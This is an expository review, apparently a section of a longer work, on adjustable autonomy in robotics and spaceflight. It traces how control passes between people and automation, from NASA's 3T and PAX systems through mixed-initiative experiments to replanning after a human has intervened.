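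Earlier tests in the series had used conventional control software that needed a lot of manual work, which would be impractical for a crew far from Earth. Schreckenghost, Ryan and colleagues (1998) explained in *Intelligent Control of Life Support Systems for Space Habitats* that 3T was supposed to handle normal operation and expected faults, leaving people only the exceptional or novel situations.

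### Moving gas between people, wheat and an incinerator

The four-person crew lived in the sealed chamber for 91 days, and wheat grew in a separate chamber. The wheat absorbed carbon dioxide and produced enough oxygen for one person. Physical and chemical equipment regenerated oxygen for the other three. During parts of the test, an incinerator burned the crew's solid waste every four days, which used stored oxygen and produced more carbon dioxide for the wheat.

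The gas transfer system moved both gases between the two chambers, an airlock, the incinerator and several pressurised tanks. 3T ran it around the clock for 73 days, and each layer had its own job:

- **The planning layer** managed oxygen storage, since both the crew and the incinerator needed oxygen. It also scheduled the airlock, which the team used for waste incineration as well as for germinating, planting and harvesting crops.
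- **The sequencing layer** controlled the flow of gas. It kept oxygen and carbon dioxide at their target levels in the plant chamber, and oxygen at its target level in the airlock during incineration. It also issued warnings and ran recovery procedures when something went wrong.
- **The control layer** connected the software to the hardware and recorded data.

A person could do the work of any layer. An engineer could set the overall strategy in place of the planner, choose the order of control actions in place of the sequencer, or activate the skills that operated individual pieces of hardware. Dorais and colleagues found this useful even before the system was complete, because they could install the layers one at a time from the bottom up.

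### Taking over the oxygen supply

An engineer who wants to try a different way of distributing oxygen can disable automatic oxygen transfer while 3T continues to supply carbon dioxide to the wheat. The engineer then reroutes the oxygen by hand, perhaps sending it to the crew chamber instead of storing it for the next incineration.

These manual commands go through 3T, which doesn't overwrite them while manual control is active. Without that rule, the sequencer might treat a valve the engineer had just opened as an error and close it again. The separate monitoring software keeps issuing warnings and tracking the changes. When finished, the engineer turns automatic oxygen transfer back on.

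Engineers could suspend as little as a single procedure or as much as a whole subsystem. They did this throughout the test to tune the control strategies, because nobody had run a biological air system like this for so long. Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues (2002) wrote in *Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions* that engineers suspended the automatic strategy and entered revised actions by hand.

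### Hours at the console

In earlier tests, engineers spent at least 16 hours a day at the life-support workstation in two eight-hour shifts, or at least 112 hours a week. In Phase III, gas transfer typically needed 6 to 8 hours a week, plus 6 hours for each incineration and 3 hours for each planting and harvest. With an incineration every 4 days and a harvest every 16 to 24 days, the total is about 17 to 20 hours a week.

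More than half of that time went to incineration. The team shut down the incinerator's software between burns, so engineers had to restart it and reconnect its data each time. They also had to calibrate sensors and copy data logs to a central computer three times a week.

The drop from 112 hours to 20 is not a controlled comparison, for several reasons:

- The earlier figure covers the workstation for all the life-support systems, while the later one covers only gas transfer.
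- The earlier figure describes how long people were on shift, and some of that time may have been spent waiting.
- Nobody ran the Phase III gas system manually for a similar period to see how much work it needed.
- Ground staff were on duty 24 hours a day during Phase III, so somebody was available when an alarm sounded in the control room.

The figures show that gas transfer could run for long periods without an engineer constantly at its console, but not how much of the saving came from 3T.

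### Four reasons to step in

Schreckenghost identified four kinds of situation in Phase III that required a person to intervene. The design had features to deal with each:

| Reason | Example | Features that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Novel operations or uncontrollable events | Engineers tried new ways of controlling the gases | Switching between manual and automatic control during operation; activating single skills by hand |
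| Missing instruments | A sensor needed calibration, or a measurement required laboratory analysis | Taking the sensor out of the control loop; software requests for laboratory results |
| Safety | People were working in the plant chamber | Interlocks that suspended automatic control |
| User preference | An engineer preferred a certain instrument or gas level | Choosing instruments, and changing targets and warning thresholds without stopping the software |

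Wheat steadily uses up carbon dioxide, so the sequencer would normally keep adding more, but the gas is dangerous to people at high concentrations. The team therefore used an interlock, which blocks an action while a certain condition holds, to suspend injection whenever somebody was in the plant chamber.

During calibration, an engineer may expose an oxygen sensor to a test gas. If the software still relied on that sensor, it might respond as if the air in the whole chamber had changed. Taking the sensor offline prevents this. In Phase III, either a person or the software could take a sensor offline, and automatic control adapted to its absence.

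Biological systems also caused unexpected problems that no feature was designed to handle. Some of the wheat died after nutrients leached away, and people had to plant extra crops and adjust the nutrient balance by hand.

The same group later used 3T to recover drinking water from waste water in a laboratory, with no crew depending on it. Four linked subsystems removed different impurities, and the control software ran for 98.75 per cent of the time between spring 2001 and spring 2002, which implies four or five days of downtime. Engineers could now monitor the system from their offices. One engineer was on call each week, checked it three or four times a day, and went to the laboratory to fix occasional problems such as network faults. Microbes sometimes clogged the first subsystem, and someone had to remove a layer of them. Schreckenghost and colleagues didn't report how often people intervened,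 so the 98.75 per cent figure doesn't measure how independently the software ran.

### Following astronauts through telemetry

In the shuttle arm project, astronauts did all the work and 3T only monitored them. The arm was about 15 metres long and had six joints. Astronauts operated it with two hand controllers and several switch panels, while specialists on the ground checked that they followed the procedures and that the equipment responded properly. NASA wanted to move this checking on board, using an assistant that Dorais and colleagues described as a "flight controller in a box".

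Bonasso and colleagues built the first version in about two months, with 35 RAPs and 75 skills. An experienced flight controller explained the crew's procedures to them. They left out the planning layer because those procedures already specified what to do.

The developers first tested the software live on STS-80, a 17-day flight in November 1996. It ran on the ground and received the shuttle's telemetry, but the crew didn't know about it and did nothing to help it keep up. The developers had the flight plan, but the schedule changed often, so they used switch settings to detect when each procedure began. For example, when an astronaut turned the arm selection switch from its normal "off" position to "port", the developers started the RAP for powering up the arm. At first they watched for these cues themselves, but activities could be delayed by hours, so they wrote RAPs to detect them.

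Once a procedure had started, event monitors checked for evidence of each step, such as a switch position or the movement of a joint. The arm's position also served as evidence. Before certain tests, the crew had to move the arm to a particular place by driving its joints in a set order. If the arm reached the next position before the software prompted the crew to move it there, the RAP skipped ahead. In one case, the arm was already in its final position after two of the four expected movements, and the RAP ended successfully.

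### Lost data and skipped steps

The software handled missing data mainly by waiting, checking again and retrying. If the data returned before the retries ran out, the RAP could detect that a switch had moved and then continue. This worked less well for a brief action that left no lasting trace.

During a test of the individual joints, the telemetry cut out several times about halfway through. The software registered that the arm had left the required mode and waited for it to return. By the time the data came back, the astronauts had finished the test and started another procedure. The software could follow the crew's later work but had missed much of the test it was supposed to check.

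In the same test, the software falsely reported that every joint had stalled. Its telemetry labels differed from mission control's, so it read each joint's speed as zero. After the developers corrected the labels later in the flight, the software reported that two joints were moving sluggishly while the arm handled a satellite. A separate display confirmed that the joints were moving more slowly than the astronauts had commanded.

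The crew also skipped two brake checks. The official procedure required them to try moving a joint with the brakes in the wrong setting for the current mode, to confirm that the joint didn't move. The software waited for each check, timed out, and resumed with the joint tests that followed.

This flexibility made the software useful for following a crew but made its reports harder to interpret. A timeout could mean that an astronaut had skipped a step, was working slowly, or had done something during a gap in the data. An inspector would need more evidence before concluding that the crew had made a mistake.

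Bonasso and colleagues reported that the software tracked four of the five checkout procedures on STS-80, including the joint test with the missing data. It could not follow the hand-controller test because the crew performed it too quickly. On STS-82 in February 1997, the astronauts kept closer to the official procedure and the software tracked that test to the end. The software may not have improved, since the crew's pace had changed too.

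### What the astronauts asked for

In spring 1997, the developers demonstrated the assistant to astronauts trained on the arm. They used a simulator to show it guiding checkout procedures, monitoring satellite handling and responding to faults, with manual, semi-autonomous and autonomous control.

Dorais and colleagues reported that the astronauts generally reacted positively. However, the shuttle's electronics couldn't support autonomous control of the arm until NASA upgraded them, which would take some time. The astronauts therefore asked the developers to work on the manual version first. A year later, the astronauts saw a version that showed the list of steps, the expected switch settings and a three-dimensional view of the arm. They praised the combination as the best available for shuttle arm operations and for assembling the space station.

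The developers gave no survey results or error measurements, and they were describing reactions to their own product. Still, the astronauts' request shows that they wanted help with procedures even when they had to perform every action themselves.

### Automating NASA procedures one step at a time

The 2008 work on space station procedures, with its manual, automated and consent settings, built directly on the shuttle arm assistant. Schreckenghost and colleagues found that the existing procedures lacked some information that software needed. For example, a procedure might list closing an isolation valve before opening a flow valve. That order could be essential for safety, or the writer could have chosen it because it was easy to remember. People learned the difference in training, but it was often missing from the written procedure. To automate a step, the team had to record what must be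 true before it starts and how to tell when it has finished.

Automating steps gradually, without recertifying the procedure each time, also suited an organisation cautious about automation. Certifying new flight software could take more than six months, and reluctance to allow automated operations had delayed automated scripts aboard the space station by over ten years.

Bell and Kortenkamp (2011), in *Embedding Procedure Assistance into Mission Control Tools*, developed this into an assistant called PAX and connected it to a simulation of the space station. Their example procedure moved one of the station's computers from "off" to "standby". In manual mode, PAX displayed live readings beside the instructions and marked incorrect values in red, but the operator had to send each command and mark each instruction as complete. In automated mode, PAX checked the readings, sent the commands,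 and stopped if a check failed.

Operators could add breakpoints, skip instructions or restart from a chosen point. Skipping was important because flight controllers often attached temporary notes to leave out part of a procedure. PAX could not detect when the situation called for such a change, so an operator still had to decide whether the procedure was appropriate.

### Procedure software in 2025 and 2026

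PAX became part of PRIDE, a set of tools for writing and running electronic procedures. According to NASA, PRIDE grew out of small-business research contracts that the agency began awarding to the Houston company TRACLabs in 2006.

*Integrated Mission Operation Concepts for the Dream Chaser Cargo System* (Gabbert, Devereaux and colleagues, 2023) describes how Sierra Space set up PRIDE for an uncrewed spaceplane that would carry cargo to the space station. A scheduling program can start a procedure automatically at its planned time. PAX then runs the automated steps and pauses at any that need a person. If nobody responds, the procedure waits indefinitely, which is safe only if the spacecraft can remain in that state. The paper covers preparations for flights, so it doesn't show how well the arrangement works during a mission.

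In 2026, electronic procedures replaced large paper manuals on Orion, the crewed capsule for the Artemis II mission around the Moon, according to Plant Services' *The Industrial Science Report*. NASA says the procedures guide the crew through planned tasks, highlight readings on the displays and queue up commands. They also link to the system that warns the crew of faults.

This resembles the help astronauts had requested for the shuttle arm, where software would prepare each step and a person would carry it out. Queuing a command is different from sending it automatically, and NASA's description doesn't mention switching individual steps between manual and automatic. Orion has extensive automation elsewhere. According to NASA's *Avionics and Software*, Orion's flight software supported both automated and manual operation on Artemis II, and the crew can take manual control at any time.

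## Deciding when control should pass and who decides

Orion's crew can take manual control at any time, so they decide when control passes. This works for a crew already watching the displays, but it doesn't help an operator who is busy elsewhere when a robot gets stuck. A designer therefore has to decide who may start a transfer of control and how to tell when a transfer is worth making.

### Human, system and mixed initiative

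Under human initiative, only the person can start a transfer. For example, an operator who sees an arm drifting takes over, and hands control back when satisfied. Under system initiative, only the software can start one, for example by calling the operator after a failed grasp. Under mixed initiative, either the person or the software can start a transfer.

Human initiative fails if the operator doesn't notice a problem, and system initiative fails if the robot doesn't. Sellner, Heger and colleagues (2006) compared the options in *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly*, which describes three robots building a frame with help from a remote operator. They favoured system initiative when operators have other work and the robots detect their own errors reliably. They recommended mixed initiative in every case if the robots miss most of their failures.

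Hardin and Goodrich (2009), in *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*, compared all three forms in a simulated wilderness search. A supervisor had ten minutes to find five missing people with 200 robotic searchers, while also sorting the objects the searchers found into the missing people's belongings and irrelevant items. Under system initiative, the searchers swept the map in widely spaced lines, and some began a closer search whenever the supervisor recognised a belonging. Under human initiative, the supervisor had to assign the searchers, who often stopped when they finished an area. Under mixed initiative, the supervisor could redirect any searcher, while the others kept choosing areas for themselves.

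In an experiment with 18 people, the three forms gave these averages:

| Initiative | Map covered | Searchers' idle time | Time to classify an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Almost 90% | None | 163 time steps |
| Human | Under 55% | 18% | 923 time steps |
| Mixed | 63% | None | 550 time steps |

System initiative covered the most ground but found the fewest missing people. Human initiative and mixed initiative found the same number, but mixed initiative interrupted the supervisor's other work less.

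An earlier experiment with 12 people had shown no significant difference in finding missing people. For the second experiment, Hardin and Goodrich slowed the searchers and halved their chance of spotting anything, which made the supervisor's judgement more valuable. The advantage of mixed initiative therefore depends on the person having something useful to contribute. According to Hardin and Goodrich, it also requires that the robots can make progress without waiting for the person, and that the person can understand and redirect many robots quickly.

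### Comparing expected times

Sellner and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University used what they called sliding autonomy, in which control of single subtasks moves back and forth between robot and person during the work. The researchers thought no fixed rule, such as having the robot try twice and then ask for help, could suit every case. Before each attempt at a subtask, their software estimates how long the subtask will take to finish if the robot makes the next attempt and how long if the person does, then chooses the quicker option.

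The estimates come from records of earlier attempts. In the assembly work, a robot that had just failed was more likely to fail again, and failed attempts often took much longer than successful ones. The software therefore keeps separate figures for each number of earlier failures. In simplified notation, the rule is:

T(i, j) = min{ R(i, j), H(i, j) }

R(i, j) = p_i × s_i + (1 − p_i) × [ f_i + T(i + 1, j) ]

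H(i, j) = q_j × u_j + (1 − q_j) × [ v_j + T(i, j + 1) ]

- **i** and **j** are the numbers of times the robot and the person have already failed at this subtask.
- **R** and **H** are the expected times to finish if the robot or the person makes the next attempt, and **T** is the smaller of the two.
- **p_i** is the robot's chance of success after i failures. A successful attempt takes **s_i** on average and a failed one takes **f_i**.
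- **q_j**, **u_j** and **v_j** are the same three figures for the person.

The equations are recursive because, if the robot fails, the software must choose among the same options again, with one more failure recorded and time f_i already spent.

The recursion has to stop somewhere, because the records do. Suppose they contain no case in which the robot had failed more than m times before an attempt. The rule then assumes that the next attempt beyond the records is certain to succeed, and takes as long as a success after m failures:

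p_(m+1) = 1 and s_(m+1) = s_m

It makes the same assumption about the person. Sellner and colleagues considered this assumption harmless when there is a reasonable amount of data, since a long run of failures is unlikely.

### When the robot should give up

Suppose a robot succeeds on its first attempt with probability 0.75 and, if that fails, on its second with probability 0.4. A successful attempt takes 60 seconds and a failed one takes 120. The person always succeeds in 150 seconds, including the time to get oriented, and takes over if the robot fails twice.

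At the start, letting the robot try has an expected time of 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × (120 + 150) = 112.5 seconds. This beats the person's 150, so the robot goes first. If it fails, a second attempt has an expected time of:

0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × (120 + 150) = 186 seconds

The person would need only 150, so the person should step in after the first failure.

Now suppose the records contain no third attempts. The rule assumes that a third attempt would succeed in 60 seconds, so the estimate for the second becomes:

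0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × (120 + 60) = 132 seconds

This is less than 150 seconds, so the robot keeps trying. If its real chance of success on the third attempt is still only 0.4, and the person takes over after that, retrying will take about 208 seconds on average, almost a minute longer than calling the person at once. The optimistic assumption does the most harm when a robot is new or a failure is rare, because that is when the records are shortest.

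The person's speed matters just as much. Using the figures above, and assuming the person still takes over after a second failure, someone who needs less than 100 seconds should do the subtask from the start, and someone who needs more than 240 seconds should let the robot try again after its first failure. An extra minute and a half to get oriented can therefore change the decision.

A beginner's average time is a poor predictor of the next attempt, because beginners improve quickly. Sellner and colleagues instead predicted each new operator's next time by fitting a logarithmic learning curve to their earlier ones. After about 15 to 20 attempts at a subtask, performance usually levelled off and the software went back to using averages.

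The software could also take control back. Operators rarely gave up control voluntarily, so an attempt counted as a failure if it took much longer than usual. After such a failure, the software compared the two estimates again.

### Flaws in the expected-time rule

Sellner and colleagues admitted three weaknesses in their approach. The first is that an operator can't refuse a subtask. If the software calculates that the person is faster and the person hands the subtask back, the software repeats the calculation, usually gets the same answer, and immediately returns the subtask to the person. The researchers considered letting the operator force the robot to make the next attempt, or declare that they were unwilling to do the subtask.

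The rule also gives too much credit to whoever finishes a job. If the robot fails just before the end, its attempt counts as a failure and timing restarts for the person, who may need only a few seconds to finish. The records then make the operator look very fast, so the software will call that operator more often.

Lastly, the rule leaves out the operator's workload, so several robots may ask the same person for help at once. Suppose the operator in the example is busy with another robot for the next minute. Handing over to the operator now takes 60 + 150 = 210 seconds. A second attempt still has an expected time of 186 seconds, because the operator will be free by the time the attempt fails, if it does. The robot should try again, but the rule counts only the 150 seconds, so the robot calls the operator. Sellner and colleagues suggested also counting the time the operator needs to clear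 any waiting requests.

The rule also accounts only for time, so a failed attempt that bends a beam counts the same as one that just wastes two minutes. The group considered adding the costs of labour, hardware and repairs, but left this for later.

### When nobody answers

The expected-time rule assumes that a person will respond when called. If nobody does, the software can wait, as it does on Sierra Space's cargo spaceplane, but the delay can cause problems.

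In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) proposed planning in advance for a lack of response. Their transfer-of-control strategy is a conditional sequence of actions that either pass a decision between the software and a user or change an arrangement with the rest of the team to reduce the harm caused by the delay.

A scheduling assistant might need to know whether its user will make a three o'clock meeting. It could ask, wait five minutes, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes, ask again, and finally decide without the user. If four colleagues are already in the room, waiting five minutes wastes 20 person-minutes. If the user has an even chance of replying in that time, waiting is worthwhile only if their answer would save more than 40 person-minutes compared with the assistant's own guess. Postponing the meeting lets the colleagues do something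 else, so the next wait wastes less of their time.

Scerri and colleagues chose among such strategies with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of choices whose results depend partly on chance. Their model accounted for the disadvantages to the individual and the team, and they used it in a working system that helped a research group with its daily activities. The same approach could suit a robot arm holding a heavy part. The arm could put the part down before asking a second time, so that it wouldn't risk dropping it while waiting for a slow reply.

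### Learning when to ask

Another way to reduce unnecessary requests is to learn from the answers. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, described software that chooses an action and a level of autonomy together. Their example has four levels:

| Level | What the person does | What the software can learn from |
|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Performs the action | No feedback signal |
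| Verified | Approves or refuses the action beforehand | Approval or refusal |
| Supervised | Watches and can take over | An override, or none |
| Unsupervised | Nothing | No feedback signal |

The verified level works like the consent setting in the space station procedures, except that the software records each answer and estimates how likely the person is to approve a similar action next time. It then picks the level with the lowest expected cost, which includes the person's effort. It must get permission before trying a level outside its current limits, a safeguard that Basich and colleagues called gated exploration.

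They tested this on a simulated delivery robot that had to cross roads and open doors on a campus. The doors were blue, green or red, but the colours meant different things in different buildings, so the robot could learn which doors it was allowed to open only from people's responses. On its first run over a fixed route, it asked for approval for 46 per cent of its actions. By the 150th run it had stopped asking, and it did 87.5 per cent of the actions unsupervised and left the rest to a person. Learning this took about 275 responses, most of them early on.

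A second simulation shows that the right level of autonomy can change during a manoeuvre. A car must enter the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. It can stop and ask for approval before pulling out, but waiting for an answer in the other lane is dangerous, so the only choices permitted there at first were supervised driving and handing control to the person.

Basich and colleagues proved that the software will eventually settle on the best level of autonomy in every situation, provided that it keeps encountering all of them, the person answers consistently, and it can reach that level through steps the person allows. However, "best" depends on the person's opinion of the robot. A supervisor who refuses too often will keep a capable robot asking for approval, and one who approves without looking will teach it to stop asking. The software also can't learn a distinction it can't perceive. If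 a robot can open doors only by pushing, but can't tell which ones have to be pulled, a supervisor's sensible answers will look random to it. These tests used simulated people, so the results don't show how consistent real supervisors would be.

### Conflict for control

*Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2019) tested mixed initiative with real operators. A small wheeled robot could drive itself to a point on a map or follow the operator's joypad. Under mixed initiative, the operator or the software could switch between the two at any time.

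The software judged progress by comparing the robot's speed with the speed that a route planner considered ideal. To avoid reacting to every brief slowdown, it smoothed the difference:

E_t = 0.06 × e_t + 0.94 × E_(t−1)

e_t is the latest shortfall in speed and E_t is the running average. In the first version, the software switched control when E_t passed 0.07 metres per second. If the shortfall suddenly rose from zero to 0.1 metres per second, the largest the software allowed for, E_t would pass that threshold after 20 readings. This version switched far too often in a pilot test. The next version used less abrupt categories of error and never switched while the robot was reversing, since the driver was probably trying to get out of trouble.

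The average times to complete the driving task were:

| Control | Simulated robot, 16 people | Real robot, 12 people |
|---|---|---|
| Joypad only | Not compared here | 366 s |
| Human initiative | 419 s | 328 s |
| System initiative | 392 s | Not tested |
| Mixed initiative | 374 s | 350 s |

In the simulation, sensor noise disrupted the self-driving at some points, and a puzzle about rotated shapes distracted the operator at others. Mixed initiative was significantly faster than human initiative, and operators found it less demanding. But the same people had done the human-initiative runs seven months earlier, so they had already practised. The switches started by the software are also unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because they made up only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average mixed-initiative run, and four of the 16 people had none.

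The experiment with the real robot varied the order of the modes to balance out the effects of practice. Operators searched part of a university building for hazard signs and for stuffed animals that stood in for disaster victims. Human initiative was significantly faster than the joypad alone. Mixed initiative was slower on average than human initiative, though not significantly, and control passed between operator and robot 15 times per run, compared with 9 under human initiative.

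Chiou and colleagues attributed much of the extra switching to a conflict for control. For instance, an operator would leave the route to the goal they had set and drive towards a hazard sign to read it. The software detected a lack of progress and switched to self-driving, and the operator, who hadn't finished, switched back. Other operators had the same trouble while squeezing past a box in a doorway. Several said they generally trusted the software but found it intrusive.

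Runs in which the software switched more often took longer. The conflict may have slowed people down, or people who were already struggling may have triggered more switches.

The speed measurement can't distinguish an operator who has turned away from one busy with a delicate manoeuvre, because in both cases the robot makes no progress towards its goal. Chiou and colleagues suggested that software should try to infer the operator's intention, explain the reason for a switch, and negotiate the change instead of imposing it.

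Practice may help too. In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021) had 20 people drive a simulated robot five times, ten of them with mixed initiative. In that group, ratings of how well the operator and the robot understood each other's intentions rose from 4.15 to 4.8 out of 5. Operators who gave higher ratings finished faster and switched control less often. The group was small, so this is weak evidence that better understanding caused the improvement. Participants also drove to a fixed point and back, which gave them less reason to leave the planned route than a search for hazard signs would.

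### The objection from coactive design

All these methods are for deciding who should do the next piece of work. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Coactive Design*, argued that designers should start from interdependence, the ways each party's work depends on the other's. Two musicians playing a duet may play the same notes as a soloist, but dividing up the notes isn't enough, because they also have to listen and adjust to each other.

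Some dependencies are hard, as when a robot can't enter a room because its only door is locked. Others are soft, such as a warning or a message that somebody is running late. The work can go ahead without these, but usually goes better with them. In a pilot study, 12 people in teams of various sizes collected coloured blocks from nine rooms in a set order. About 60 per cent of what they told each other was progress reports and block locations, and the share rose as the order became more complicated. A method that only assigns tasks doesn't account for most of this communication.

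Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) applied the argument to Sheridan and Verplank's levels in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. They took a single level and listed what each side needs from the other at each step. Part of their list, slightly simplified, looks like this:

| Step | What the person needs from the computer | What the computer needs from the person |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an action | The options, how they rank and what affects the choice | A request and any preferences |
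| Starting the action | The proposal, the reasons for it and the computer's confidence | Approval and any limits |
| Reporting | The state of the action and its surroundings | What to report, when, how and to whom |

If a designer lets the computer go straight from finding options to choosing one, the person no longer sees the rejected options or has a chance to state a preference, which may make it harder to catch a bad choice later. These losses appear in the list, but on the usual scale the change is only an increase in autonomy.

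Supporters of adjustable autonomy can reasonably reply that Johnson and colleagues said their approach was not meant for teleoperated systems or machines that still struggle with basic autonomy, which include many of the robots in this field. Johnson and colleagues also accepted that a machine needs some independence before it can be a useful partner. Their pilot study included no machines, so it shows what human teams talk about, but not whether robots designed this way perform better.

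Adjustable autonomy can also hand over only part of a task. Sellner and colleagues separated acting from monitoring, as 3T did, and their system could assign either one to the operator. When the camera robot lost sight of a marker, the operator could aim the camera while the software watched for the marker, which it recognised more reliably than the operator did. When a robot pushed a beam into its socket, the operator could judge from the video whether the beam was fully in.

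The hazard sign problem gives each side some support. The operator had changed goals and the software couldn't detect this, so a button for "I'm inspecting something" might have helped more than a better formula for switching. But an operator who has turned away to deal with something else won't press the button, so the software still needs a rule for when to take over or call for help.

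## Returning control after a person has changed the world

When an operator takes over a robot to inspect a sign or free a stuck bolt and then hands it back, the software has to continue from a situation it didn't create. Kortenkamp and colleagues called the difficulty of keeping the robot's information accurate through this handover the "context registration problem". That information includes the state of the world, what the other people and robots know, and which tasks are finished. If any of it is wrong, resuming work can be dangerous.

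In their two examples, a person makes it false by forgetting to secure a fastener, which they called an extreme case, or by putting a tool down at a slightly different angle, which is probably more common. A person may also do more than the robot's plan expects.

| What the person does | What the robot's memory gets wrong | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Omits a step, such as securing a fastener | The task record shows the fastener as secure | The robot lifts a module and it comes loose |
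| Causes a side effect, such as turning a tool | The tool's recorded angle | The gripper misses the handle |
| Does extra work, such as putting a cover back early | The task record shows the cover as off | The arm reaches into the bay and hits the cover |

Manual control can also change the robot itself. An operator may leave a gripper closed, for example, so that the next grasp fails.

### The fire extinguisher in the wrong gripper

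In the simulated space station task, the operator mistakenly grabbed a fire extinguisher with the robot's right gripper before grasping the light with the left. The sequencing layer waited for the left arm's grasp and then correctly marked the step as done, but the event monitor it used covers only that arm. The programmers had therefore added camera scans to the method that the grasping RAP uses when a person does the step. These scans check every other arm that could have picked something up.

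| | Actual state after both grasps | Robot's memory without the extra scans |
|---|---|---|
| Left gripper | Holding the light | Holding the light |
| Right gripper | Holding the extinguisher | Empty |
| Extinguisher | In the right gripper | In its old location |

The scans correct the last two entries. After the robot stows the light in a pouch, the operator tells it to empty the other arm. It puts the extinguisher in the same pouch, its preferred place for anything that isn't a tool. Without the scans, the robot would have had no record that the arm held anything. Correcting the robot's memory doesn't reverse the side effect, though, and an astronaut might not look for a fire extinguisher in that pouch.

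The scans worked because somebody had anticipated a grasp by the wrong arm. If the operator had knocked a switch instead, the scans would not have detected it. Kortenkamp and colleagues had to work out which manual steps might leave the robot's memory wrong while they were writing each RAP. They hoped a planner could eventually generate recovery steps as needed, which would reduce both this work and the scanning.

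### What each check costs and misses

Across the space station and TaskBoard projects, they used or proposed six ways to keep the robot's memory accurate:

| Method | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the normal event monitors running | Almost nothing, since the robot needs them anyway | Anything except the expected result |
| Watch with another sensor, such as a camera aimed at a manual switch | An extra sensor and the software to interpret it | Anything except the expected result |
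| At handback, recheck only what the manual action could have changed | A few checks | Effects the programmer didn't anticipate |
| Scan the work area periodically | Camera and computing time throughout the task | Hidden changes, and changes since the last scan |
| Locate each item just before using it | One search per item | Changes to things the robot isn't about to use |
| Ask the person | The operator's time | Whatever the person forgot or didn't notice |

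The first phase of the TaskBoard project used periodic camera scans, which could be slow and resource-intensive, so Kortenkamp and colleagues replaced them with a "locate" RAP. When the robot needs an item, this RAP searches for it if its stored location is old or an operation has just failed, perhaps because the item has moved. In some cases it also checks whether the item is working.

If a full scan takes 20 seconds and the robot repeats it every two minutes, scanning takes up ten minutes of every hour, and the information can still be almost two minutes old when the arm moves. Finding six items just before use, at five seconds each, would take half a minute in total and give fresher locations.

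However, the robot never searches for a wrench that somebody has left in the arm's path, because it has no plan to use the wrench. It can also rely on a stored location that is recent but wrong, and discover the mistake only when a grasp fails. The mistake is acceptable if the gripper closes on air, but not if the arm hits something fragile on the way.

The software can ask the person about changes that no sensor can detect. Kortenkamp and colleagues suggested basing these questions on the tests for whether each manual step succeeded. For example, the software might ask whether the fastener is secure. They also wanted the operator to see the robot's current memory and a log of what it had observed during manual control, which would make wrong entries in that memory easier to spot.

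Questioning the operator is better at revealing side effects than omissions. An operator can report having moved a tool, but may sincerely say a fastener is tight after forgetting to tighten it. If a loose fastener could let a heavy module fall, it is worth having the robot test the fastener whatever the operator says.

### When the person departs from the plan

These checks can show what has changed, but not what the person was trying to do. Sellner and colleagues encountered this limit with their assembly robots, one of which braces a joint while another inserts a beam. When an operator takes over the bracing robot, a third robot keeps monitoring through its cameras. Once it detects that the brace is in place, the robot with the beam approaches and the cameras turn to the beam's tip. The operator can position the brace in any way that works.

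The team stays coordinated only if the operator finishes the assigned step. Sellner and colleagues acknowledged that the team loses coordination if the operator does other tasks first, undoes earlier work or changes the plan. Their monitors mainly detected when a task was completed, not whether it stayed complete. Sellner and colleagues left open how to recognise a person's actions, predict their plan and make a new plan together.

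*Watching and Acting Together* (Levine and Williams, 2018) addressed the first two with Pike, a program that carries out a plan shared by a person and a robot. The plan lists each party's choices in advance. Before execution, Pike identifies the plan's causal links, each of which connects a step that makes something true to a later step that depends on it.

In one example, Alice has seven minutes to make breakfast and picks up a mug instead of a glass. In this plan only coffee goes in a mug, so Pike infers that she wants coffee and has the robot fetch the coffee grounds. She doesn't have time for both coffee and a toasted bagel, so Pike also infers that she will eat cereal, and the robot gets the milk.

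Causal links also help when something undoes earlier work. Suppose Alice chooses juice, which leaves time for a bagel, but her cat knocks the toaster oven onto the floor and breaks it. Toasting the bagel requires the toaster oven, so Pike immediately rules out the bagel and the robot helps with cereal instead. In the assembly task, a similar link could make the software keep checking the brace until the beam is installed.

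Monitoring only what later steps need takes less work than scanning everything, but it would miss the extinguisher if no later step used it or that gripper. Pike also needs a plan that already contains the person's options, and it assumes that people act rationally. If an operator closed the wrong gripper by mistake and the plan allowed either one, Pike would treat the mistake as a deliberate choice.

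In *Accommodating Human Variability in Human-Robot Teams through Theory of Mind*, Hiatt, Harrison and Trafton proposed a way for a robot to interpret a person's unexpected actions. The robot simulates several versions of the person, each with different knowledge and beliefs, and looks for the most likely explanation. An operator holding the extinguisher may have confused left with right, or may believe that the extinguisher is the thing to move. The robot could wait in the first case, but should say something in the second.

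Speaking up has a drawback too, because it interrupts people. The software in *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs* (2023) penalizes communication when choosing actions. If it infers that the plan has failed and a teammate might not know, it explains the failure.

### Replanning around extra work

Extra work by a person is easiest to handle when the steps can be done in any order. In an experiment in *Visual Task Modeling and Automated Planning for Humanoid Robots in Education* (2026), a person moved items between containers by hand. The system then took a new picture, and software using ChatGPT-5 used it to update the task state. The robot can then drop the finished actions from its plan and suggest one of the remaining ones.

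Construction is harder because each part may depend on others. *From Perception to Symbolic Task Planning* (Chen and Deng, 2026) presents software for robots that build timber wall frames alongside people. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, compares an overhead picture with the design and lists the installed parts. If the list differs from the expected result of the robots' work, the software treats the difference as a human intervention and revises the plan.

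In one example, a worker installs a short stud above a window before the robots get to it. The software cancels that task and gives one robot a neighbouring stud to install, while the other robot continues with the stud it was already picking up. The planner keeps every existing assignment that is still possible, so one person's action doesn't change everyone's work.

Chen and Deng tested the planner in simulation, with 100 runs for each condition. With two robots and no intervention, the frame took 17 rounds of planning and work. The average was 21.6 rounds when a simulated worker sometimes removed supporting parts and 15.2 when the worker helped. A simpler planner that reassigned the available tasks each round needed about as many rounds, but it sometimes moved tasks from one robot to another. Chen and Deng's planner averaged zero such changes after interventions, so its advantage was stable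 assignments more than speed.

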